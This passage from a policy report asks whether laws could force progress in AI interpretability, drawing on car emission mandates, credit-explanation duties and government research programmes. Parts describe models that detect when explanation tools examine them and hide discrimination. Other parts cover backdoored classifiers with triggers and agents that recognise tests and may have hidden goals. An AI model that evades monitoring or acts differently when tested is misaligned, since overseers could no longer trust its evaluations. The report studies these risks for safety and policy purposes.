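| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

The law allowed the EPA to suspend the deadline for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Five manufacturers applied in early 1972. EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused them all in May, and four sued. In February 1973 a court told him to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one because a refusal could damage jobs and the economy.

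Ruckelshaus granted the delay that April, with conditions set out in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). He set national interim limits that he thought most models could meet without converters. For California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits strict enough to require converters on every new passenger car. Carmakers would then learn to mass-produce converters without risking a national shutdown. Ford and General Motors had proposed interim limits for California that they said would require converters.

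The converters spread faster than the rule required. About 81% of new cars in the 1975 model year had one. General Motors fitted them to every car because they let engineers tune engines for fuel economy and because the company had already invested heavily in them. These first converters reduced emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides.

Congress further postponed the full standards in 1974, and the EPA did so again in 1975 because of a fear, later shown to be unfounded, that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates. That year a General Motors executive said that a "three-way" converter, which would handle all three pollutants, was only a theoretical possibility. In 1976 Volvo presented a car with one. It emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, well within the original targets. The American firm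 Engelhard supplied the catalyst, and the German firm Bosch supplied the sensor that controlled the mixture of air and fuel. In 1977 Congress nevertheless gave carmakers more time and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. By the 1981 model year, 69% of new cars had three-way converters, fuel injection or both. Resilience's *How California’s war on smog* (2026) describes today's cars as 99% cleaner than those of 1970 and attributes much of the improvement to the converter.

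The court's reasoning illustrates the credibility problem, since a regulator can hardly shut down a whole industry for missing a deadline. But carmakers could not be sure the deadline would be delayed, and the EPA found a smaller threat it was willing to carry out in one state.

A safety rule for the same companies had a less successful start. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe how another federal agency ruled in 1970 that cars must protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which officials expected to mean airbags. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Airbags returned in large numbers only in the late 1980s, mainly because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Earlier researchers argued that the EPA's threat was more believable because the EPA needed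 Congress to approve longer delays, while the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues reply that the complexity of each technology may also have mattered. If the earlier researchers are right, a law on AI should make it hard for the regulator to grant delays on its own.

### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required large carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. At the time, only battery-powered cars could qualify.

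The board had misjudged the batteries. According to the National Research Council, the board predicted in 1990 that by 2000 an electric car would cost about $1,350 more than a petrol car. Its estimate of the difference rose to $5,000 to $10,000 by 1994 and about $20,000 by 2000.

An expert panel advised the California Air Resources Board before its 1996 review that suitable batteries would not be on sale until 2000 or 2001, even if everything went well. The board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% target for 2003. In exchange, seven carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars into demonstration programmes. The board's announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, describes a programme that leaves the number of electric cars offered to the market.

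The board then weakened the 2003 target too. In 1998 it let large carmakers meet up to 60% of their obligation with cars that emitted almost nothing, and in 2001 it let them meet another 20% with advanced vehicles, including some petrol-electric hybrids. Carmakers sued, and a 2003 settlement let them meet much of the requirement by producing a total of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008. The board's own staff had warned in 2000 that the constant revisions were holding back the market because nobody could plan around them.

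The mandate did produce some research. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion on zero-emission cars, and Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests the rule may have prompted the company to build its pioneering electric car, the EV1. A second panel of battery experts concluded in 2000 that the work had undoubtedly improved batteries for hybrids. The National Research Council still judged in 2006 that electric cars did not appear economically viable.

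That judgement is now out of date. Zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1% of new car purchases in California in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). But these sales came more than twenty years after the original deadline, and the 1990 rule may have had little to do with them. Even if a technology eventually succeeds, a mandate may fail to produce it when the regulator needs it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a particular model could not wait two decades for the evidence.

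### How well the comparison fits interpretability

Pollution regulators could measure what they wanted to reduce. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) notes that car rules specified both a limit and a way to test for it, so firms could choose any device that passed. When Engelhard announced in 1972 that a converter had met the 1975 standards after 50,000 miles, Ford objected that Engelhard had used unusually pure petrol and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Engineers could settle such a dispute by repeating the test under the official conditions. Interpretability auditors have no official test to settle a disagreement about whether a circuit is faithful to a model's mechanism.

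A more basic difference is that regulators already had an instrument to measure exhaust when they set the limits for cars. In this comparison, the exhaust corresponds to the harm a model might do, and the converter to whatever prevents that harm. Interpretability is often closer to the measuring instrument. A duty to prove with interpretability that a model has no hidden goal would require developers to invent that instrument as well.

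Engineers also knew in principle how to solve the problem. Scrubbers had existed for over forty years before the national standards, and carmakers had tested catalysts since the 1950s. The National Research Council's definition of a technology-forcing standard requires that firms can meet it with technology already shown to be feasible in an experiment or pilot project. Feasibility does not guarantee success, however. Electric cars already ran in 1990, but their batteries cost too much.

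Some interpretability tools would meet the definition for a narrow task. Probes have detected flaws that researchers planted and knew how to look for, so a regulator might reasonably require better performance on such flaws. Nobody has shown, even in a pilot, how to establish that a frontier model has no hidden goal, and a rule requiring this would be riskier than California's electric car mandate.

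Outside suppliers were important in all the successful cases. Scrubber makers entered the market once the law created customers. Engelhard and its competitor Universal Oil Products stood to profit from strict car standards, so they had a reason to contradict carmakers who said the standards were impossible to meet. This helped regulators tell whether firms could not comply or had not tried. But suppliers took a risk by speaking out. Engelhard's officials said Chrysler had dropped the firm to punish it for doing so, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic.

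An independent supplier of interpretability tools would be in a weaker position than a catalyst maker. A catalyst maker could test its product on any car it bought, but a supplier testing its tools on a frontier model would need white-box access, which means permission to examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. Normally only the developer can give this. The supplier would also have few potential customers, because there are few frontier developers, whereas the 1990 sulphur dioxide law eventually covered more than 2,000 power plants. A law could require developers to give qualified outsiders access. Governments could also use public money to create customers, as they have tried to do with purchase commitments for vaccines.

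Finally, the engineers had a fairly stable target. The limit for hydrocarbons stayed at 0.41 grams per mile even as Congress postponed it, and the chemistry of sulphur dioxide is the same in every coal plant. By contrast, a model trained against a detector may come to evade it. Cars took about a decade after the 1970 law to meet most of its targets. Over such a period, an interpretability method would have to keep working through many generations of models.

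Legal requirements can also change, as the makers of dry scrubbers found in 1990. Even California's right to set its own car standards, which rests on a decades-old exemption, is still in dispute. *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court temporarily stopped the EPA from requiring Congress to approve that exemption.

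### Rules that create a demand for measurement

Supporters of mandates can reply that regulators need not wait for good measures, because rules create demand for them. The car standards provide some support for this. From 1969, a legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls, so outsiders had little reliable information about what was possible. The 1970 law required the EPA to decide whether carmakers could meet the standards, so it held hearings and carried out its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* uses this history to show how regulators produce knowledge for themselves and others.

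Measurement improved in later decades. Manufacturers now have to test cars that customers have driven for tens of thousands of miles, and regulators can order a recall if the emissions are too high. The results also help manufacturers check whether their laboratory tests predict how emission controls will wear. General Motors and Ford voluntarily introduced computers that monitored the emission controls on their 1981 models. California's regulators saw their potential, widened the scope of the monitoring and made it compulsory.

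In each of these cases, however, engineers could check a new measure against a direct analysis of the exhaust. Interpretability researchers can make a similar check only when they know what is wrong with a model, usually because somebody planted the flaw. The car standards therefore support a more limited mandate for now. A law could require developers to run their detectors on models with planted flaws, let outsiders do the same, and publish how often the detectors fail, without yet making release depend on the score. Like the EPA's decision to start with California, this would give every developer experience before a stricter rule applied. Public money could pay for the test models and for independent researchers to study them, much as the EPA paid for the prototype scrubbers at Shawnee.

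## What existing legal duties to explain AI have produced

Laws on automated decisions are a closer precedent for interpretability than pollution rules, because they require firms to explain how a system reached its result. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to information about automated decisions since 2018. Firms can usually comply with both laws by giving post-hoc explanations, so they have had little legal reason to study what happens inside a model.

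### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant its main reasons, or that they have a right to ask for them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a main reason, such as "age of automobile", because it looks odd. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

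The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
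|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 30 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Length of residence | 17 | 20 | 3 | 19 | 2 |

The main reason is existing debts under the first comparison and payment history under the second. Both comparisons accurately reflect the scorecard, which only adds up points, and the commentary allows either.

Choosing the reasons is harder with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A large debt might matter a lot for an applicant with a low income and hardly at all for one with a high income, so the model assigns no fixed number of points to debt. The lender needs another method to divide the result among the factors. The commentary allows any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it does not explain what that means for a model without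 points. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) noted that the commentary on choosing reasons had not changed materially in more than 20 years.

The CFPB tried to clarify the duty with two circulars. In the first, it told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In the second, issued the following year, it told them not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason was inaccurate (CFPB, 2023).

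The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the agency said it might reissue some of the withdrawn guidance. Two later articles in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional nevertheless treat such guidance as current. *Governing AI Post Reg B World* says the guidance on AI still applies. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports a new circular from May 2026 with much the same content as the first, but this report is unconfirmed.

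The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* does not list credit notices among the three main subjects. One change could still reduce lenders' interest in how their models work. The new rule states that the Act does not make lenders liable for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, and such liability gave lenders a reason to look for these effects.

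### Whether lenders check their reasons

The CFPB published some evidence on compliance in the January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights*, a report on its examinations of firms that use credit scoring models. According to the summary of the car loan findings in JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, some lenders used models with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

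The CFPB found that these lenders had not established whether their reasons were accurate, although they had been under a legal duty to be accurate for decades. Such a duty therefore does not necessarily lead firms to measure accuracy. The findings do not establish that the reasons were wrong, and they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the CFPB chose which firms to examine.

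Other pressures may improve practice. Liput advises lenders to document how they turn a model's output into reasons, so that fair-lending reviewers can check the reasoning independently. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced a governance framework for AI in August 2026. National Mortgage Professional reports that the framework extends some of these expectations to lenders' suppliers. Lenders that want to sell mortgages to Fannie Mae therefore have a commercial reason to keep better records, though the explanations in those records may be no better.

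A lender can also avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked which requirements in two sets of government purchasing rules AI experts could check. They report that developers can already build models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, for data that fits in a table. Credit applications are data of this kind. An applicant may be better off with a true explanation from a simple model than a doubtful one from a complex model. But this choice adds nothing to our knowledge of complex models, and frontier developers have no simple model that could do the same work as theirs.

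### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this is a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it is.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment.

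An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already complied, although it had provided nothing more. The customer sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to decide what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It also included scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

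The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the score it had disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal.

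The words "actually applied" set a standard of fidelity that a plausible but false explanation would fail, but this standard is much lower than the faithfulness a safety claim needs. A company can find out how different data would have changed a result by rerunning the model with those data, without learning anything about its internals.

The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. A company that wants to withhold protected information must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Shen and colleagues warn that releasing information about a model can expose private data or help people game the system, and confidential review reduces both risks. A similar procedure could let a regulator examine a frontier model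 without publishing its weights.

The customer waited more than five years between the first court's ruling and the CJEU's. She also had an unusual advantage, because the company's explanation plainly contradicted its decision. Someone given a false explanation that matched the decision would have had no obvious reason to challenge it.

The right now covers many credit scores. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with someone, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The European Commission has since proposed amending the GDPR, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendments as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

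### The AI Act's later deadlines

The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit, employment and education. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right, so the GDPR will still govern many cases.

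Article 13 has produced no evidence yet because its duties for these systems have not begun. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. National Law Review reports that the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment now begin on December 2, 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The section that contains it, on remedies in the Act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, was also due to apply from August 2026, but Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system.

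A company that spent money preparing for Article 13 must now wait more than a year longer for any legal benefit. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that firms would believe a timetable of future rules, and this delay gives companies a reason to doubt the next timetable.

### Research that the duties encouraged

The clearest link between these laws and research is the counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have to be different for them to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it with the GDPR in mind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that people need to understand a decision, contest it or change their circumstances, and that a company can help them do this without explaining how the model works internally.

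The method searches for the smallest change that would produce the desired result:

minimise λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x*′ is the altered version, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for that version, and *y*′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises outputs that differ from *y*′, and the second measures the size of the change to the data. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching *y*′.

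The answer depends on how the company measures the size of a change. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least $10,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $12,000 scores $6,000, so they could qualify by earning $4,000 more or owing $2,000 less. In dollars, paying off debt is the smaller change. But if incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the rise in income is a fifth of the usual variation and the cut in debt is two-fifths, so earning more is the smaller change on that scale.

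Shen and colleagues identify the choice of distance as an unsolved technical problem. They add that if the suggested change makes the application very unlike those the model learned from, the model might approve it but a loan officer might not. They also point out that "meaningful explanation", the phrase in one of the sets of rules they studied, has no general definition because people need different things in different situations.

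The law's influence on feature-attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, is harder to establish. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), before the EU adopted the GDPR, and justified it mainly by users' need to know when to trust a model. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), building on a game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lenders and their suppliers later had a legal use for such tools, but that does not show that the law caused anyone to invent them. DARPA was also funding explainable AI research at the time, so a rise in publications after the GDPR would not show how much was due to the law.

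The history of US credit law suggests that a duty to explain produces little research as long as existing methods can satisfy it. Lenders had to give reasons for denying credit for decades before LIME and SHAP appeared, and could do this by comparing points on a scorecard. Explaining complex models became a large research field only once such models were in wide use. The laws may have increased demand for explanations and steered some research towards explaining individual decisions. This evidence is much weaker than the patent record for scrubbers.

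### Tests of feature-attribution methods

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a firm could use these tools to hide discrimination. LIME and the common version of SHAP make many altered copies of a person's data and measure how the model's output changes. Many of the copies look unlike any real person's data, so a firm can build a model that detects them.

The researchers built models that exploited this weakness. One used records of criminal defendants and based its decisions on race alone for real records, but on an irrelevant feature when it detected an altered copy. LIME mostly reported the irrelevant feature and missed race. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also often failed to rank race first. The researchers got similar results with data on credit applicants and on crime in different communities.

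This experiment shows what a dishonest firm could do but gives no evidence that any lender has done it. The model evaded the tools by detecting when they were examining it, as a frontier model with a hidden goal might.

Firms that try to explain their models honestly also face the difficulty that explanation methods can disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had come across methods that disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including credit applications, text and images. They compared which features the methods identified as most important, how they ranked them, and whether they found that each feature raised or lowered the result, and the methods often disagreed. In a further study, many practitioners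 faced with conflicting explanations trusted a favourite method or did not know how to choose.

The methods may disagree because they address different questions, as the two comparisons in the credit commentary do, so disagreement alone does not prove that any of them is wrong. But when methods disagree, a regulated firm could run several and report the most convenient answer.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably answer certain questions. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its output for a reference case. It is linear if, when two models' outputs are added together, the scores for the combined model are the sum of the scores for the two. SHAP and Integrated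 Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients requires access to the model's internal calculations, so white-box access alone does not solve the problem.

Completeness can mislead. Suppose a credit model that uses only income gives a reference applicant with $20,000 a score of 0.2 and a real applicant with $40,000 a score of 0.5. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, 0.3, to income. In one version of the model, the score keeps rising above $40,000, while in another it peaks there and then falls. The attribution is 0.3 in both, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning a little more would help.

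Bilodeau and colleagues treated such questions as tests with a yes-or-no answer. They proved that, when models can be flexible enough, any test based only on these attributions has a worst case in which:

share of true "yes" cases it identifies + share of true "no" cases it identifies ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method may do better on a particular model, especially a simple one. But in the researchers' tests on trained neural networks, common methods often did little better than guessing.

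The recommended approach is to state exactly what somebody wants to know, then run the model on the relevant inputs. In the example, the lender could enter an income of $41,000 and see whether the score rises. For many questions a rejected applicant would ask, this takes less computation than an attribution and is more reliable. The best way to comply with a duty to explain individual decisions may therefore require no interpretability.

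### What frontier laws now ask

Neither of the main US state laws on frontier models requires interpretability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans, and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer could comply with either law using behavioural tests alone. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The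 code lists methods for making a model's written reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure, but developers can choose their measures.

### Why a duty to support safety claims could differ

Credit notices and GDPR explanations serve people who want to challenge a decision or get a better one next time. These people need a short account of one result, and most lack both the expertise and the access to check it. Firms therefore gain little from making an explanation more faithful if the recipient can't tell the difference, as the multitask argument predicts. These laws may still serve applicants well, even though they have failed to advance interpretability.

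Under a duty to demonstrate safety, a developer would present its evidence to a reviewer who could employ experts, demand white-box access, ask for error rates, and refuse permission until the developer answered. The developer would then have a reason to improve evidence that an ordinary applicant could not judge.

A lender can run its model once more to learn whether another $1,000 of income would have changed the decision. A developer claiming that its model has no hidden goal would have to rule out harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has thought to test. Running the model again cannot do that, so the developer would have more reason to look inside it.

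However, this advantage would disappear if the regulator accepted behavioural tests as enough evidence for such a claim, or accepted an interpretability report without checking it. The CFPB's examinations show how easily the second could happen. Credit law already required lenders to give accurate reasons, but they had not tested the accuracy of theirs, even though they could have done so by running their models on altered applications. Developers have no equally simple check for a hidden goal. A law on frontier models would need to require evidence of how often a method fails, and give the regulator enough staff and access to repeat the tests.

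## What government research programmes have produced

Explanation laws gave firms little reason to study how their models work inside, but governments have also funded such research directly. DARPA began funding work on explaining AI in 2017, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Britain's AISI later started their own programmes. These programmes have produced tools, experiments and better access to models. No developer or regulator appears to have used evidence from them to support a safety claim about a frontier model, although the two newest have had little time to produce such evidence.

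### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's software toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) reports that, after an open call in 2016, DARPA hired eleven teams to build systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation, and that the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. One of the eleven, led by the company Charles River Analytics, received a four-year contract worth close to $8 million (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*).

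The intended users were people who had to act on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts sorting through images or operators directing drones. Some teams altered neural networks so that they learned features a person could recognise, and some used simpler models with a clearer structure. Others treated the model as a black box and fitted an approximate explanation to its behaviour, as LIME does. This last approach yields post-hoc explanations, so the programme paid for much more than interpretability.

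Charles River's project was among the closest to interpretability. Its researchers probed a network to find out how it represented concepts that people use. They then included or removed each concept in experiments and built a causal model of how the concepts affected the output. Anthropic's researchers used similar reasoning years later when they swapped Texas features for California ones, though this does not show that they took the idea from DARPA's programme.

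Gunning and Aha argued that nobody could score an explanation automatically, so the teams had to test whether it helped people. They planned to compare four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with none, and a standard system that could not explain itself. For example, analysts might make the right decision 70% of the time with the standard system, 74% with the new system without explanations, and 80% with full explanations. The explanations would then account for six points of the ten-point improvement, and the change of system for the other four. Few studies of explanation laws have separated these effects so carefully.

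Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing, that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

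These results are useful for designing systems for analysts, but they do not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. People may like a false explanation, or even make better decisions because of it. The programme partly checked for this by also testing whether users could predict what a system would do next. In a Rutgers University and GE Healthcare study of X-rays, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. An unfaithful explanation would often fail such a test. But a model that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears would pass, because users would predict it correctly in every case they saw.

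One of the programme's tools did look for hidden triggers. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier by training it to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark, such as a small coloured patch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the tool, which alters ordinary images until the classifier changes its answer. If the classifier is poisoned, the alterations can resemble the mark. The user picks out a suspicious colour or shape, adds it to other images, and checks whether the classifier gets those wrong too.

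In September 2020, according to Turek, a person using this tool outperformed automated detectors alone. The team also found that an approximate trigger could fool a poisoned classifier, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it. Of the work in the briefing, this came closest to supporting a claim that a model has no hidden flaw. But a reviewer would also need to know how often the tool missed a poisoned classifier, and Turek gave no error rates.

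The method is hard to apply to language models. A person can recognise an odd patch in a picture, but the trigger in a language model might be a date, a topic or a sign that the conversation is a test. Much of the rest of the programme's work also concerned image classifiers and simulated vehicles. The programme's main lasting contribution is its experimental method of testing explanations on people and intervening on a model's concepts to find out what they do. In 2026 DARPA still judged that many interpretability methods show only that a feature mattered to a decision, not what caused the decision, and that they do not scale to larger models and more varied uses.

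### NSF's safety grants and shared access to open models

NSF funds mainly academic research and relies on outside experts to review proposals. In 2023 it awarded the first $10.9 million in grants under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. NSF wanted systems that researchers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. It invited proposals to inspect models' internal logic for behaviour that black-box tests would miss. Seth and Sankarapu give the same reason for needing interpretability. But the programme covered robots and control systems as well as language models, so its budget doesn't measure spending on interpretability. NSF also had no frontier models of its own to offer the researchers.

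NSF addressed part of the access problem with a $9 million award to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for studying large open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one is expensive. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which would fill more than ten of the 80-gigabyte processors that laboratories commonly use. Few university groups can afford that many processors for a single experiment.

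With the shared service, a researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which activations to read or change. The program goes to a server that already has the model loaded, and the server sends back only the results, so many researchers can share one copy of the model. They can disable a circuit or swap one feature for another, which they must do to measure faithfulness. Other groups can repeat the experiment on the same model.

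A service like this makes the research behind a safety claim cheaper and easier to check, though it does not produce the claim itself. It can offer only models whose weights are public. A method that works on an open model might fail on a developer's private one, which is the model the developer would have to show is safe.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. It received more than 800 applications and awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged roughly £450,000. An expert board advises the project. Recipients can also get computing time, credits for commercial models, and regular advice from AISI researchers.

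The unusually mixed group of funders includes the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropic funders, and four companies with a commercial interest in AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Maurer and Scotchmer's argument for matched funding supports this arrangement, but a company may prefer research that helps it sell a model to research that could delay a release. Having many funders limits any one company's influence over which projects are chosen.

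In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for work on either of two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to build systems that do not try. Interpretability could help with both, since a monitor might detect a harmful plan and a developer might check that training had not produced one. But AISI also invites work in economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation, which could help with both problems too. The £27 million is therefore an upper limit on what the project spent on interpretability, and probably far above the true figure.

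AISI's agenda bears more directly than DARPA's earlier XAI programme on the safety claims that are hardest to support. For example, AISI asks whether a technique will still work on future models, which XAI's user studies did not address. However, most of the projects are too recent to judge whether they have answered such questions.

AISI has also changed its plans for a second round. It first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. Subsidies avoid the problem of making promises believable, as Jaffe and colleagues noted, but only for money already awarded. A university deciding whether to train more interpretability researchers has to guess whether there will be another round, much as a developer has to guess whether a government will enforce a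 deadline.

### AI Forge: the plan, the workshop and the first call

AI Forge resulted from the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a technology development programme to advance interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks). The plan put DARPA in charge and had it work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

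DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. On June 1 it published the 15 research challenges the participants had agreed on, and invited universities to describe what they could contribute. NSF describes the work as "precompetitive", meaning that companies can share it without giving up an advantage over one another.

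DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. As a result, only one of the five interpretability challenges clearly requires researchers to look inside a model.

| Challenge | What researchers would do | Requires a look inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Yes |
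| Black-box analysis of long failures | Trace a failure to its origin in a long series of interactions | No, it rules out access to internals |
| Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for different users and keep checking that they are true | Not necessarily |
| Interpretability of agents | Reconstruct an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory | Not necessarily |
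| Evaluation of scientific discovery | Judge whether AI-generated science is correct, even when it surpasses human experts | No |

The first challenge could contribute directly to a safety case. DARPA wants operators to be able to audit a model and predict its behaviour from tested causes. This would be an advance on the XAI programme, which mainly measured whether explanations helped their users. Under the third challenge, DARPA warns that automating explanations could produce fluent accounts that are unfaithful to the model and lead people to trust it too much.

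Some of the work most relevant to hidden goals is in the field of AI control. One challenge is to build a secure enclosure for an agent whose goals may differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that predict how an agent will behave in use, even though capable agents may learn to recognise tests. DARPA wants these tests to provide evidence for a broader assurance case that also draws on interpretability, monitoring and containment. This assurance case closely resembles a safety case, but would concern whether a system is fit for a military or intelligence mission.

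DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026). It set a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle, covering salaries and overheads but not computing. DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions.

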